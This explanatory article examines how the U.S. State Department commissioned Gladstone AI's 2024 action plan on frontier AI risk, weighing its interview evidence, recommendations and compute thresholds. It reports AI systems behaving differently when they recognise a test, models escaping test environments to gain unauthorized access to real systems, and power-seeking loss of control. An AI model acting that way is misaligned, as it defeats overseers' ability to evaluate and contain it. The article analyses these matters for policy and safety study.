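# The U.S. State Department's Commissioning of the Gladstone AI Risk Assessment

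## How the State Department requested the assessment and chose Gladstone AI

In October 2022, a U.S. State Department office that funds work against weapons proliferation offered up to $250,000 for an assessment of the security risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs government employees on the technology, won the award. It delivered a 247-page action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, 2024), on 26 February 2024 and released it publicly on 11 March. The plan calls for sweeping controls on the companies that build the most powerful AI, and it represents its authors' views, not the Department's. TIME published the first press account, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, on the day of the release.

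A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The action plan defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which these companies hope to build, as an AI system that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains, such as making long-term plans that would work in the real world. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. If a misaligned system is capable enough, the result may be loss of control, in which humans fail to contain or correct it. Solving misalignment would not prevent weaponization, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still be used as a weapon.

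### Why a nonproliferation office took up AI

The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund (NDF), then part of the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN), paid for the assessment. Two later State Department funding notices, both from 2024, describe the fund's work. *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* says that NDF projects aim to keep weapons of mass destruction (WMD), missiles and destabilizing conventional weapons away from terrorists and other "rogue entities", and to secure, remove or destroy existing WMD. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* describes the fund as well equipped for unanticipated or unusually difficult circumstances, and as filling urgent gaps that no other part of the government can.

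The same notice gives NDF's reasons for treating AI as a proliferation problem. AI could quickly spread technical information and specifications for WMD. And if AI systems, models or expertise leaked, by accident or by design, malicious actors could use them to improve their weapons. This is familiar ground for a nonproliferation official. A trained AI model is in one respect like a weapons design: few organizations can produce one from scratch, but a thief who copies it gets most of what the makers had. (NDF wrote this more than a year after it commissioned the assessment, so it is only a rough guide to the fund's thinking in 2022.)

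Misalignment fits the mandate less well. An AI system that pursues its own goals is not a weapon passing from one party to another, so an office that controls transfers has no obvious tool against it. NDF's later AI notices were narrower. When a prospective applicant asked whether the 2024 security notice was about aligning models or about conventional cybersecurity, the fund answered in the State Department's *Response to Questions on NDF Funding Opportunity* that it primarily wanted cybersecurity. The molecular-models notice covered AI for chemical and biological design, because models that search for new medicines can also find molecules about as potent as nerve agents. The department issued another notice under that title in 2026, and by then the fund was in the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). The 2022 request was therefore unusually broad for the fund's AI work, probably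 in part because of the people who had been briefing the bureau.

### Gladstone and its early briefings

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who were Gladstone's chief executive and chief technology officer when the plan was released. They had earlier run an AI company that went through Y Combinator when Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, ran the startup incubator. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, they said their worries began with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. In 2020, GPT-3 led them to conclude that models become more capable as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power, and that this scaling was already well under way. They checked this view with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, and soon afterwards left their company.

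They spent the next year on technical research and on briefing defense and national security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. The SuperDataScience podcast episode *AGI* introduced Jeremie Harris as a co-founder of the AI safety company Mercurius who had briefed senior people in the UK Cabinet Office, the Canadian Cabinet and the U.S. Departments of State, Homeland Security and Defense. About a year before ChatGPT came out, the brothers were also teaching courses for senior U.S. security officials on large language models and the possible dangers of scaling them further.

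Mark Beall, the third author, had worked in the government that the brothers were trying to reach. According to *Mark Beall*, his faculty biography at Thunderbird School of Global Management, he was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, led the design of the Defense Department's AI education strategy, and also worked at Amazon Web Services. He was Gladstone's chief executive when the firm briefed ISN but had left by the time the plan came out.

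Accounts differ on when the three founded the firm. VentureBeat gives 2022, while GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, puts it in the year before the commission, which would be 2021. Both dates can be right because there are two companies. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal procurement and grant data, lists both Gladstone AI USA, Inc., a Virginia corporation founded on 7 October 2021 (*Gladstone Ai Usa*), and Gladstone.AI, Inc., a Delaware corporation founded on 23 August 2022 (*Gladstone.Ai*). The Virginia company registered for federal contracts and assistance eight days after its founding, so its owners had government work in mind from the start.

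Finding a customer took longer. The Harrises told TIME that officials at many of their earliest briefings agreed the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team or department's job. In late 2021 the brothers reached ISN, whose teams, according to TIME, have an inter-agency mandate covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that he and his colleagues "happened upon" a State Department team that understood why larger models mattered. He and Beall then briefed the bureau, which issued its request in October 2022.

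This account comes from the founders and flatters them, but it is believable. In 2021 no U.S. agency had clear responsibility for catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI, so one would expect officials to say it was not their department. The government has said much less about what happened. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the agency had commissioned the report. Egan paraphrases the official as saying that the agency constantly assesses how AI fits its goal of protecting U.S. interests.

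### The funding notice

On 26 October 2022, ISN posted notice SFOP0009226, titled "Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security" (HigherGov, 2022). The notice of funding opportunity, a public invitation to apply for federal money, described an open competition for a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly at the research and development stage. That emphasis directed applicants to what might go wrong inside the labs, before any product reached the public.

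NDF also wanted proposals to cover both intentional and accidental harm, "including misalignment resulting from advanced AI R&D." Misalignment was a standard term among AI safety researchers by then, but an unusual one for a weapons office. Applications closed on 28 November, 33 days after the posting. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later, so the public alarm that followed did not prompt the bureau to ask about misalignment.

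In its 2022 notice, NDF offered a modest maximum of $250,000 for an assessment. It expected to make one award and did not require the winner to contribute its own funds. NDF offered $2 million and $4 million in its two AI notices of 2024, but for more work, which included pilot security measures at a foreign AI developer in one case and testing safeguards in the other.

The listing is inconsistent about eligibility. The standard field names only nonprofit organizations with tax-exempt status, but the field for additional information opens the competition to U.S.-based organizations generally, including educational institutions and for-profit firms. The notice's description matches this broader wording, under which Gladstone, a for-profit corporation, qualified.

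TIME reported that the assessment could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks the bureau monitors. The Department did not respond when TIME asked what it had decided. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris called such commissions "standard practice" and said that national security agencies order them when a technology moves fast and they lack the staff to understand it fully.

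### A contract or a cooperative agreement

The notice was for a cooperative agreement, which is distinct from a contract under federal law. However, TIME described the award as a federal contract worth $250,000, and Jeremie Harris told GZERO that "we were awarded the contract."

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a procurement contract when the principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant or a cooperative agreement when the principal purpose is to transfer something of value, usually money, to a recipient who will carry out a public purpose that a statute authorizes. The agency chooses a cooperative agreement over a grant if it expects to be substantially involved in the work.

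By this test, the choice looks a little odd. If TIME described the purpose correctly, the assessment was meant to help the bureau form its own view, which sounds much like a service for the government's direct use. The bureau could reply that a study of AI proliferation serves a wider public purpose, and that NDF ordinarily pays for projects through assistance awards. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the statute's dividing line is unclear for research and advice.

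Substantial involvement can mean quite a lot. The U.S. Department of State spelled out the terms it envisioned for the 2024 molecular-models awards, and although Gladstone's terms may have differed, they give an idea of how NDF works:

- NDF regularly advises the recipient on methods and tasks, so that the work stays in line with the priorities of the bureau and the administration.
- It reviews major milestones with the recipient's key staff every quarter.
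- It uses the government's relationships to help identify partners and stakeholders, and facilitates dialogue with them.
- It comments on or clears work plans, workshop materials and other deliverables, and gives approval where necessary before the next phase begins.

Gladstone may also have worked in stages. In their bibliography, Harris and colleagues cite their own 2023 document, "Deliverable 2", a survey of AI technologies and research trajectories. The firm therefore wrote more for the project than the action plan, and the Department had probably seen much of the analysis well before February 2024.

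Calling the arrangement a contract therefore overstates how far the Department dictated the product, though officials may have followed the work more closely than they would under an ordinary grant. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the Department had asked Gladstone to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis." Gladstone could take regular advice from the agency and still fill that role, but advice meant to keep the project in line with an administration's priorities would make it somewhat less neutral.

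### When the award began

In a statement quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, Gladstone said the State Department commissioned the assessment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. VentureBeat reported that work on the plan began that October. TIME, citing public records, dated the commission to November, as did GZERO.

The award was probably not made on any of these dates. The bureau had only just asked for proposals in October, and it accepted applications until 28 November. A November award would have left at most two days to choose a winner, which seems too short for a real review. The October date most likely refers to the request for proposals, and the November date to the close of the competition or perhaps to a nominal start date in whatever record TIME consulted.

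Harris and colleagues write that they developed the plan over thirteen months, which, counting back from 26 February 2024, suggests they started in late January 2023. HigherGov lists 11 January 2023 as the date of the most recent award to Gladstone AI USA, Inc., 44 days after applications closed. This timing is consistent with NDF's later practice, since NDF said in its 2024 notices that applicants should expect word within 90 days of the deadline. It also leaves about two weeks for the parties to settle a work plan before the thirteen months begin.

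The recipient's identity is also consistent with this. According to HigherGov, the Delaware company first registered for federal awards on 1 March 2023. Recipients generally need an active registration before an agency can make an award, so in January only the Virginia company could receive the money.

Still, the match is an inference. HigherGov shows neither the agency nor the amount for the January award, and no record with those details has turned up on USAspending, the government's public spending database. Gladstone's founders were already training defense officials, so the award could belong to another customer. The State Department seems more likely given how well the dates line up, but an award record would be better evidence.

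### How open the competition was

The competition was formally open. ISN published the notice, and any U.S.-based organization had almost five weeks to apply. But Gladstone AI, the eventual winner, had already been in contact with the bureau for about a year and had briefed it on the risks that the notice described. Nobody else is known to have had the same opportunity.

This should be interpreted cautiously. Officials who know little about a subject need to learn about it, and consulting experts before writing a request is normal and often sensible. American universities and nonprofit groups were already studying misalignment in 2022, so the term did not apply only to Gladstone's work. Gladstone also had weaknesses as an applicant. NDF's 2024 security notice gave technical understanding a weight of 30 percent and past performance on earlier awards a weight of 20 percent. If the 2022 reviewers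 used similar weights, Gladstone, then about a year old, would have gained on technical understanding, which it had been able to demonstrate in its briefings, and probably lost ground on its record.

Gladstone's advantage was mostly information. It knew which questions the bureau was asking and how the bureau's officials thought about them, and it had months to prepare for a subject that other applicants may have discovered on 26 October. Agencies can narrow such a gap by taking written questions and publishing the answers, as NDF did for its 2024 security notice. The HigherGov entry for the 2022 notice shows a single version, last updated on the day it was posted, and no sign of a similar exchange.

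The federal procurement rules in force in 2022 generally barred a company from competing for a services contract if it had helped write the work statement or had supplied material that led directly to it. Those rules do not cover cooperative agreements, the form used here. There is no evidence that Gladstone drafted any part of the notice, and giving a general briefing is very different from drafting. But under a procurement contract, someone would have had reason to ask where the scope of work came from, and a losing bidder could have protested to the Government Accountability Office, which generally does not hear protests over assistance awards.

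Jeremie Harris also defended the firm's independence by telling VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organizations with a vested interest in the outcome. That addresses a suspicion that AI companies or advocacy groups were behind the report, but not Gladstone's own interest in selling briefings and training on AI risk. A government that took the risk more seriously would be a better customer for these services.

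Most likely, Gladstone helped create the demand for the assessment and was then the best-prepared bidder to meet it. This is common in government consulting and breaks no rule known to apply here. How much the head start mattered depends on who else applied and how the reviewers scored them, but no published account of the award gives even the number of applicants.

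## Whom Gladstone interviewed and how far the evidence goes

Gladstone's account of conditions inside the frontier labs depends mostly on what people told the firm. Harris and colleagues say they spoke to more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, people at large cloud companies and AI safety groups, specialists in security and computing, and "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. Egan reports that the firm spoke to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the firm also met researchers at American and British universities, AI auditing companies and civil society groups.

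Harris said that he and his colleagues already knew who the leading people in the field were and had talked with many of them. They then tried to reach every important group with informed views, including lab leaders, people skeptical of AI risk and worried researchers. Social scientists call this purposive sampling, in which a researcher picks people for what they know instead of drawing them at random. It suits a study of a few secretive companies, since a random sample of AI researchers would include few who had seen the relevant systems. But the result depends heavily on the researcher's judgment and contacts. GZERO also asked whom Gladstone took most seriously, but Harris didn't answer that question, at least in the edited interview.

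The authors describe their sources as "conversations." Egan and GZERO call them interviews, which suggests more formal sessions with prepared questions, perhaps the same ones for everyone. Some may have been like that, but others could have been informal chats with friends. Harris told GZERO that he had "friends at the frontier labs."

Neither the plan's executive summary nor the press coverage includes an interview protocol, a list of participants or a count by group. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, went through the longer document section by section and still wanted basic statistics, such as what share of the people asked thought their lab was unprepared. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and mostly agrees with the plan about the risks, mentions that it has acknowledgements, but a list of names would not show who said what or how many disagreed.

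Gladstone also held workshops for officials and weapons experts from across the U.S. government. According to Harris, participants discussed AI's national security risks and then "red-teamed" the firm's analysis and recommendations, looking for weaknesses. This was useful because a biological weapons expert can notice when a supposed AI-enabled attack is impractical, and an official can often tell whether an agency has the powers that a recommendation assumes. But neither is likely to know whether an AI lab monitors its experiments. Harris did not tell GZERO what the participants criticized or what Gladstone changed in response, so it's hard to judge how much the workshops improved the plan.

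### What lab employees said

Much of the published testimony appears in TIME's companion article, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). One person at an unnamed lab described what the Gladstone report called a "lax approach to safety," which came from a desire not to slow the work on more powerful systems. Another worried that their lab had too few containment measures to stop an AGI from escaping its control, even though the lab thought AGI might arrive soon. Mowshowitz discusses a third account, in which a major lab tested, without monitoring or controls, newly enhanced AI agents whose abilities it did not understand well. He thought this was terrible practice but that the danger at the time was probably minimal.

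As a possible explanation for such behavior, Harris told GZERO that the labs were under pressure to build more powerful systems and increasingly hired people who cared more about capabilities than about risks. He also said that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome government safeguards.

The Gladstone report says that many technical staff privately considered their labs' defenses inadequate against a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. In a thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Edouard Harris added that staff at one lab had a running joke that their security was so bad they were doing more to speed up the AI work of U.S. adversaries than the adversaries were. The joke is fairly good evidence of how staff regarded their lab's defenses, but weak evidence of the defenses themselves. Mowshowitz believed it was probably accurate, but found it strange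 that nobody had reported a stolen model turning up anywhere. He guessed that no one had yet made a serious attempt to steal one.

Perrigo also reports that an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices told Gladstone that the lab was gaming evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous capabilities. The lab allegedly did this by using advance knowledge of the questions to fine-tune a model (train it a little further) until it passed. Such fine-tuning may only teach the model to hide a dangerous behavior, which is easier than removing it. If true, this is among the most serious claims in the testimony, because the results would mislead a regulator who relied on them.

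The most quoted remark was about open weights, which means publishing a model's learned parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Someone at a well-known lab told Gladstone that releasing a specific next-generation model this way would be "horribly bad," because people could use its persuasive powers to "break democracy" by interfering in elections or manipulating voters. Mowshowitz expected this person to be wrong about any model that was not well above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The model's name is not public, so nobody outside the conversation can check whether the warning was right.

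These statements deserve different amounts of trust. An employee who reports that nobody monitored a test is describing something they were in a position to see. The claim that a chatbot could change the outcome of an election is a forecast about voters and political institutions, and working at an AI lab helps much less in making that kind of judgment.

### The 4 to 20 percent estimates

According to Egan, Gladstone also privately asked some experts at frontier labs how likely it was that AI would cause an incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and likely subject to significant bias.

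The exercise looks even smaller in Edouard Harris's thread, where he wrote that Gladstone had "quietly polled a handful" of frontier researchers in December. He also worded the question differently, asking for the chance of ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. The difference matters because people would probably notice an incident with global effects by the end of the year, whereas the world could start down a path to catastrophe in 2024 and show no sign of it for a decade.

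Even the first wording is vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that the winner of an election may have global and irreversible effects, so an AI operation that swung one might count. He thought 4 to 20 percent would be far too high for human extinction in a single year. For a catastrophic event, which he took to mean at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, his own estimate was near the low end of that range.

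No AI incident of obviously global and irreversible effect occurred in 2024, but this barely tests the estimates. Even the 20 percent estimate implies an 80 percent chance of a year without one, and the 4 percent estimate implies a 96 percent chance. A reader who began 2024 evenly split between the 20 percent estimate and a chance of practically zero should now favor the latter by about 56 to 44. If the choice were between 4 percent and practically zero, the split would be only 51 to 49.

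A run of quiet years would have to last 14 years to be less than 5 percent likely at a 20 percent annual risk, and 74 years at a 4 percent risk. These figures assume a constant risk, which is unrealistic when the technology changes so quickly. Polling more researchers would not shorten the test, since they were all forecasting the same year.

Edouard Harris made a similar point when he told Perrigo that the labs' approach was like Russian roulette, in which a player survives and concludes that it is safe to pull the trigger again. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is about 17 percent, which is within Gladstone's range. The analogy shows how little one survival proves, but it applies only if there is a bullet in the gun. Skeptics dispute that, and a handful of informal guesses does little to settle the question.

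Larger and better-documented surveys of AI researchers also produce worrying numbers. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. A narrower scenario cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the increase apparently came from the wording or from who answered. Gladstone's results are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

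Outsiders can look for such problems in the AI Impacts work, unlike in Gladstone's. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the group puts most questions to a randomly selected 5 to 50 percent of respondents. This does not make the respondents typical of all AI researchers, since people choose whether to take part. But the group also publishes a map of the 2023 survey showing how many people received each question, while Gladstone gives no such count for its range.

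### What anonymity and selection do to the evidence

Gladstone probably obtained some information that people would not have shared without anonymity. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many of the people who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Someone in that position might speak candidly to a government contractor but not to a reporter.

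Gladstone knew who its sources were and could weigh their seniority, their access and any grudges against an employer. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't do this or tell whether two alarming remarks came from the same lab. A lab also can't easily rebut a charge that may or may not be about it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Perrigo's request for comment.

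Selection is a bigger problem, in my view of the evidence's weak points, than invention would be.

Jeremie Harris described the project to Perrigo as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. Edouard Harris wrote that many of them "came forward" with stories. People with concerns are more likely to come forward than contented engineers, who have little reason to seek out a firm known for briefing officials on AI risk. Gladstone says it also approached skeptics, but their views hardly appear in the published testimony.

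Mowshowitz called the plan's main stories about poor safety practice "anecdata." He noted that they came from three of about 200 people, and that a skeptic could assume these were the three most worried. The challenge is fair, but the relevant comparison is with the lab employees interviewed, whose number is not public. The 200 also included Canadian officials and cloud providers, who could not have known how a lab contained its models. Gladstone may also have picked the three examples from many, so the testimony doesn't establish whether the share of worried employees was small or large.

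Other critics were harsher. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that a post on X summed up his opinion of the work, and a commenter under that post wrote that a Twitter poll would be more representative. A poll may be more representative, but it would not find the person who saw a lab gaming its evaluations, and one honest, well-placed witness is enough to show that something happened at least once.

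The testimony is good evidence that some insiders at leading labs had serious worries they did not voice in public. It is weaker evidence that particular bad practices occurred, because outsiders have to trust both the witness and Gladstone's retelling. It can't establish how common the worries were, or whether they were right about future systems, because the strength of the technical arguments doesn't depend on whether lab employees believe them.

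### The authors' interests

Gladstone sells AI briefings to government, and the action plan recommends that the government spend more on educating and training officials about AI. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the firm's next big push would be to brief more policymakers, with a focus on action consistent with the plan. The firm has since kept working for the government. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of federal awards, records a June 2025 Air Force contract with a ceiling of $5 million, for which Gladstone made the only offer. That contract concerns flight testing, so it is not evidence that the plan's recommendations brought in business. But the database classifies the firm's Air Force work as primarily education and training, the kind of work the plan recommends.

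Another concern was that Mark Beall left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited money for campaigning if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched the day Gladstone released the plan. The group told TIME it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and get legislation passed by the end of that year.

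Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive when he spoke to VentureBeat in January, weeks before the firm delivered the plan. When he shared the article on X, he wrote that safeguards were needed urgently "before we get an AI 9/11." He later praised Gladstone's work and added, "now, the real work begins." Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the committee entirely independently and that Gladstone had no part in the timing of its launch. There is no evidence against this. Still, Beall was one of three people who wrote an assessment that was meant to be neutral, and he went almost directly from that to campaigning for the kind of laws it recommended.

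The Harris brothers answer doubts about their motives partly by pointing to their years in AI start-ups, including at Y Combinator. Jeremie told TIME they "grew up with" the motto "move fast and break things" and love it, but that it stops applying when the potential harm is large enough. He also argued that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everyone, so safeguards would protect the industry. Edouard said they had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid recommending restrictions on open weights.

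This background makes it unlikely that the brothers are simply hostile to technology. They still have a commercial interest, but it is probably not the main source of bias. They had left their own company over AI risk and had been warning officials about it since 2021, before the project began. Edouard Harris wrote that they started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change their minds. He may well have meant it, but people with strong prior concerns tend to find worried interviewees more credible than calm ones, and a published protocol would have helped guard against this.

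### Later evidence from lab employees

By 2026, lab employees were making similar complaints in public. Fortune describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 frontier-lab employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked for tools that could slow automated AI development. The letter is much better evidence than Gladstone had that concern extends beyond a few people. But the signatories were self-selected, and supporting such tools does not mean agreeing that one's own lab has poor security or games its tests.

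In September, Jacob Coxon, who said he had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His charge closely resembles what Gladstone's anonymous sources had said, but readers know who made it, and the companies can answer him.

The same article reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. These incidents are more informative than testimony, but they involved newer and far more capable models, so they do not show what controls the labs had in 2023. They do make it easier to believe the employee who told Gladstone that their lab was not ready to contain what it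 was building.

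## What the report found and recommended

Gladstone's action plan is 247 pages long, though Zvi Mowshowitz counted 284 pages in the version he reviewed, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references. Gladstone also wrote "Deliverable 2", a 2023 survey with sections on the risks and the leading companies.

The authors use their own survey to support parts of the plan. In the executive summary, they warn that someone could steal the most advanced AI systems from American developers and use them against U.S. interests, and they cite only the survey for this claim.

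### The argument from competition

The report begins by arguing that the first lab to build AGI may collect most of the economic rewards, which gives every lab a reason to make its systems more powerful as fast as it can. Security and alignment research take time and bring in little revenue, so labs tend to spend too little on them, although the authors accept that some invest out of genuine concern.

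If a lab has weak security, a hostile government or criminal group could steal a model and use it as a weapon. If a lab neglects alignment, it could lose control of its own system. Both dangers grow as the technology spreads, because each new holder of a powerful model could attack others with it or lose control of it. This spread is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall chips already sold or model weights already published.

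The argument about theft assumes only that a lab has a valuable model and poor security. The argument about loss of control is more contested. TIME quotes the report as saying that advanced systems built with current techniques "could behave adversarially to human beings by default." According to Mowshowitz, the report also acknowledges that direct evidence is lacking in either direction and that the case has to rest on theory. One paper it cites, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2019, proves that in certain environments the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power or keeping options open. But the theorem is about idealized agents that act optimally, and it's unclear how well it describes the systems developers train.

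Someone who worries only about theft and weapons, and not about losing control of AI, could still support better security, export controls and limits on open weights. The case for banning the largest training runs depends much more on the risk of losing control.

Mowshowitz thought the argument was too narrow. Gladstone considers only loss of control caused by a failure of alignment, but he expects that people might hand power to AI systems that work as intended, because anyone who refused would lose to competitors who didn't.

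Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, reject the premise and consider existential risk from AI very low. The report names both men and replies that many other mainstream researchers disagree. Mowshowitz called this a duel between authorities that should not change an informed skeptic's mind, and he seems right. A better reply is that a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a wide margin of safety. However, how much a society should give up for that margin depends on how small the chance is, which LeCun and Ng dispute.

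### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues group their recommendations into five "lines of effort", a military planning term for sets of actions that serve a common aim. They want the executive branch to act quickly, which would give Congress time to pass laws and diplomats time to extend the rules abroad. Several controls would overlap, so that a single failure would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

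The report's plan begins with interim safeguards, over one to three years. The government would create an AI Observatory to follow the technology, a task force to oversee developers, and temporary safety and security rules for them. It would also tighten export controls on advanced chips, which the authors consider a major bottleneck. TIME reports that they suggest tying export licenses to on-chip technology that could reveal whether a buyer was using the chips for a large training run.

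The report names four laws that might allow the interim rules, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but notes that these laws might not apply. If they don't, it recommends asking companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz didn't expect the major labs to agree to a voluntary pause at 10²⁶ training operations without much stronger evidence of danger.

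The second line is government preparedness. It calls for working groups across agencies, training for officials, a list of warning signs, and contingency plans for specific scenarios. This is the least controversial part of the plan. Planners would also estimate how much time the government needs to respond to a dangerous development, and regulators would use that estimate to set their limits on computing power.

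The report next recommends federal funding for developing standards and for safety research, particularly on alignment methods that would still work on AGI. Some of this work could use public models, but other projects would need secure access to the labs' own systems, and some would be classified. The report also warns that evaluations can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because developers can manipulate the tests and a capable system might recognize a test and behave differently. This is a problem for the report's proposed licensing scheme, since a regulator would have to rely partly on such tests to decide whether a model was safe.

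The fourth line of effort would require legislation from Congress. A new Frontier AI Systems Administration would license the development and deployment of powerful models. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent harm and protect their model weights, with criminal penalties for the worst violations. In an emergency, the government could suspend licenses or order a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if officials couldn't later justify the order.

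Under the last line of effort, the United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and an agreement with allies to control the supply chain. Mowshowitz asked why China would join a system in which the United States and its allies controlled the chips, and he found no account of what would happen if it refused. The report lists reliable verification as an open problem, so even if China agreed, there might be no reliable way to check its compliance.

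The authors reject the objection that regulation would hurt American competitiveness. They argue that their rules would leave most AI companies alone, and that better security would help America by making its models harder to steal. They accept that development would slow somewhat, but consider this necessary to avoid imposing catastrophic risks on everyone else. The security argument is persuasive, but whether the rules would leave most companies alone depends on the thresholds. Mowshowitz thought the plan's example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development overseas, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

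He also thought the report lacked an answer to what he considers the best argument against regulation, which is that governments are bad at it and large companies often shape the rules to their own advantage. He still preferred regulation to doing nothing.

### The AI breakout timeline

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Gladstone's AI breakout timeline is how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best. A regulator could choose how much warning it wants and then calculate how much computing power to allow without tighter oversight. In the report's example, the target is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

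A rough calculation shows what such a target involves, though it does not reproduce the plan's own assumptions:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the actor must average around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second. If training uses 40 percent of that, the actor needs about 1,070 chips.

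A cluster of 1,070 H100s is small. A commenter on the review said Meta had 350,000 H100s, so the cluster would be about 0.3 percent of that one company's total. A regulator who wanted 18 months of warning would have to detect clusters of this size.

The bigger difficulty is that training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and used it to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. After one year at that rate, the same 1,070 chips could train a GPT-4 equivalent in three months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give six months. Direct estimates vary widely, so neither figure is precise.

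To keep the timeline at 18 months under the sixfold rate, the regulator would have to cut the allowance to about 180 chips after one year and 30 after two. The original 18-month figure is also somewhat high, because an actor could wait for better methods before starting. Someone who waited six or seven months and then trained for about as long would finish in roughly 13 months, assuming they learned of new methods as they appeared.

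The timeline also depends on which model an outsider is trying to match. The authors define it relative to the current best model, but their example keeps GPT-4 as the target. If leading labs used every efficiency gain to build better models with training runs of the same size, an outsider who knew their methods would still need 18 months to match the newest model, but would reach GPT-4's level in three. The fixed target is more relevant for a danger that appears at a particular level of ability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

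### The most disputed proposals

According to TIME, the report recommends that Congress outlaw training AI models above a compute threshold set by a new agency. It suggests this would moderate the race between developers and slow the production of faster chips. The agency could raise the threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous.

The plan illustrates this with tiers based on the number of operations used in training. Mowshowitz liked the structure but thought the numbers were far too low, and he proposed others:

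| Tier | Main consequence | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The developer must test the model's abilities | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | The developer needs permission and must protect the weights | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ or, more practically, 10²⁶ |
| 4 | Nobody may train the model | 10²⁵ | At least 10²⁷, more likely 10²⁸ |

GPT-4 would already fall in the forbidden tier if the outside estimate of its training compute is right. TIME instead describes the example as a limit just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Without OpenAI's own figure, it's hard to say which description is right. Mowshowitz objected that a ban at this level would either force companies to withdraw existing models or give their owners a permanent monopoly.

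One of the plan's authors commented under the review that all the numbers were examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds in a fast-moving field. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, so the authors should have used ones they would actually choose. His criticism seems fair, because although the case for tiers doesn't depend on 10²⁵, a reader can't judge the drawbacks of a ban without a rough idea of its threshold.

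Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban without an external shock. U.S. policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, not to prohibit training. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold, and that more shocks would come.

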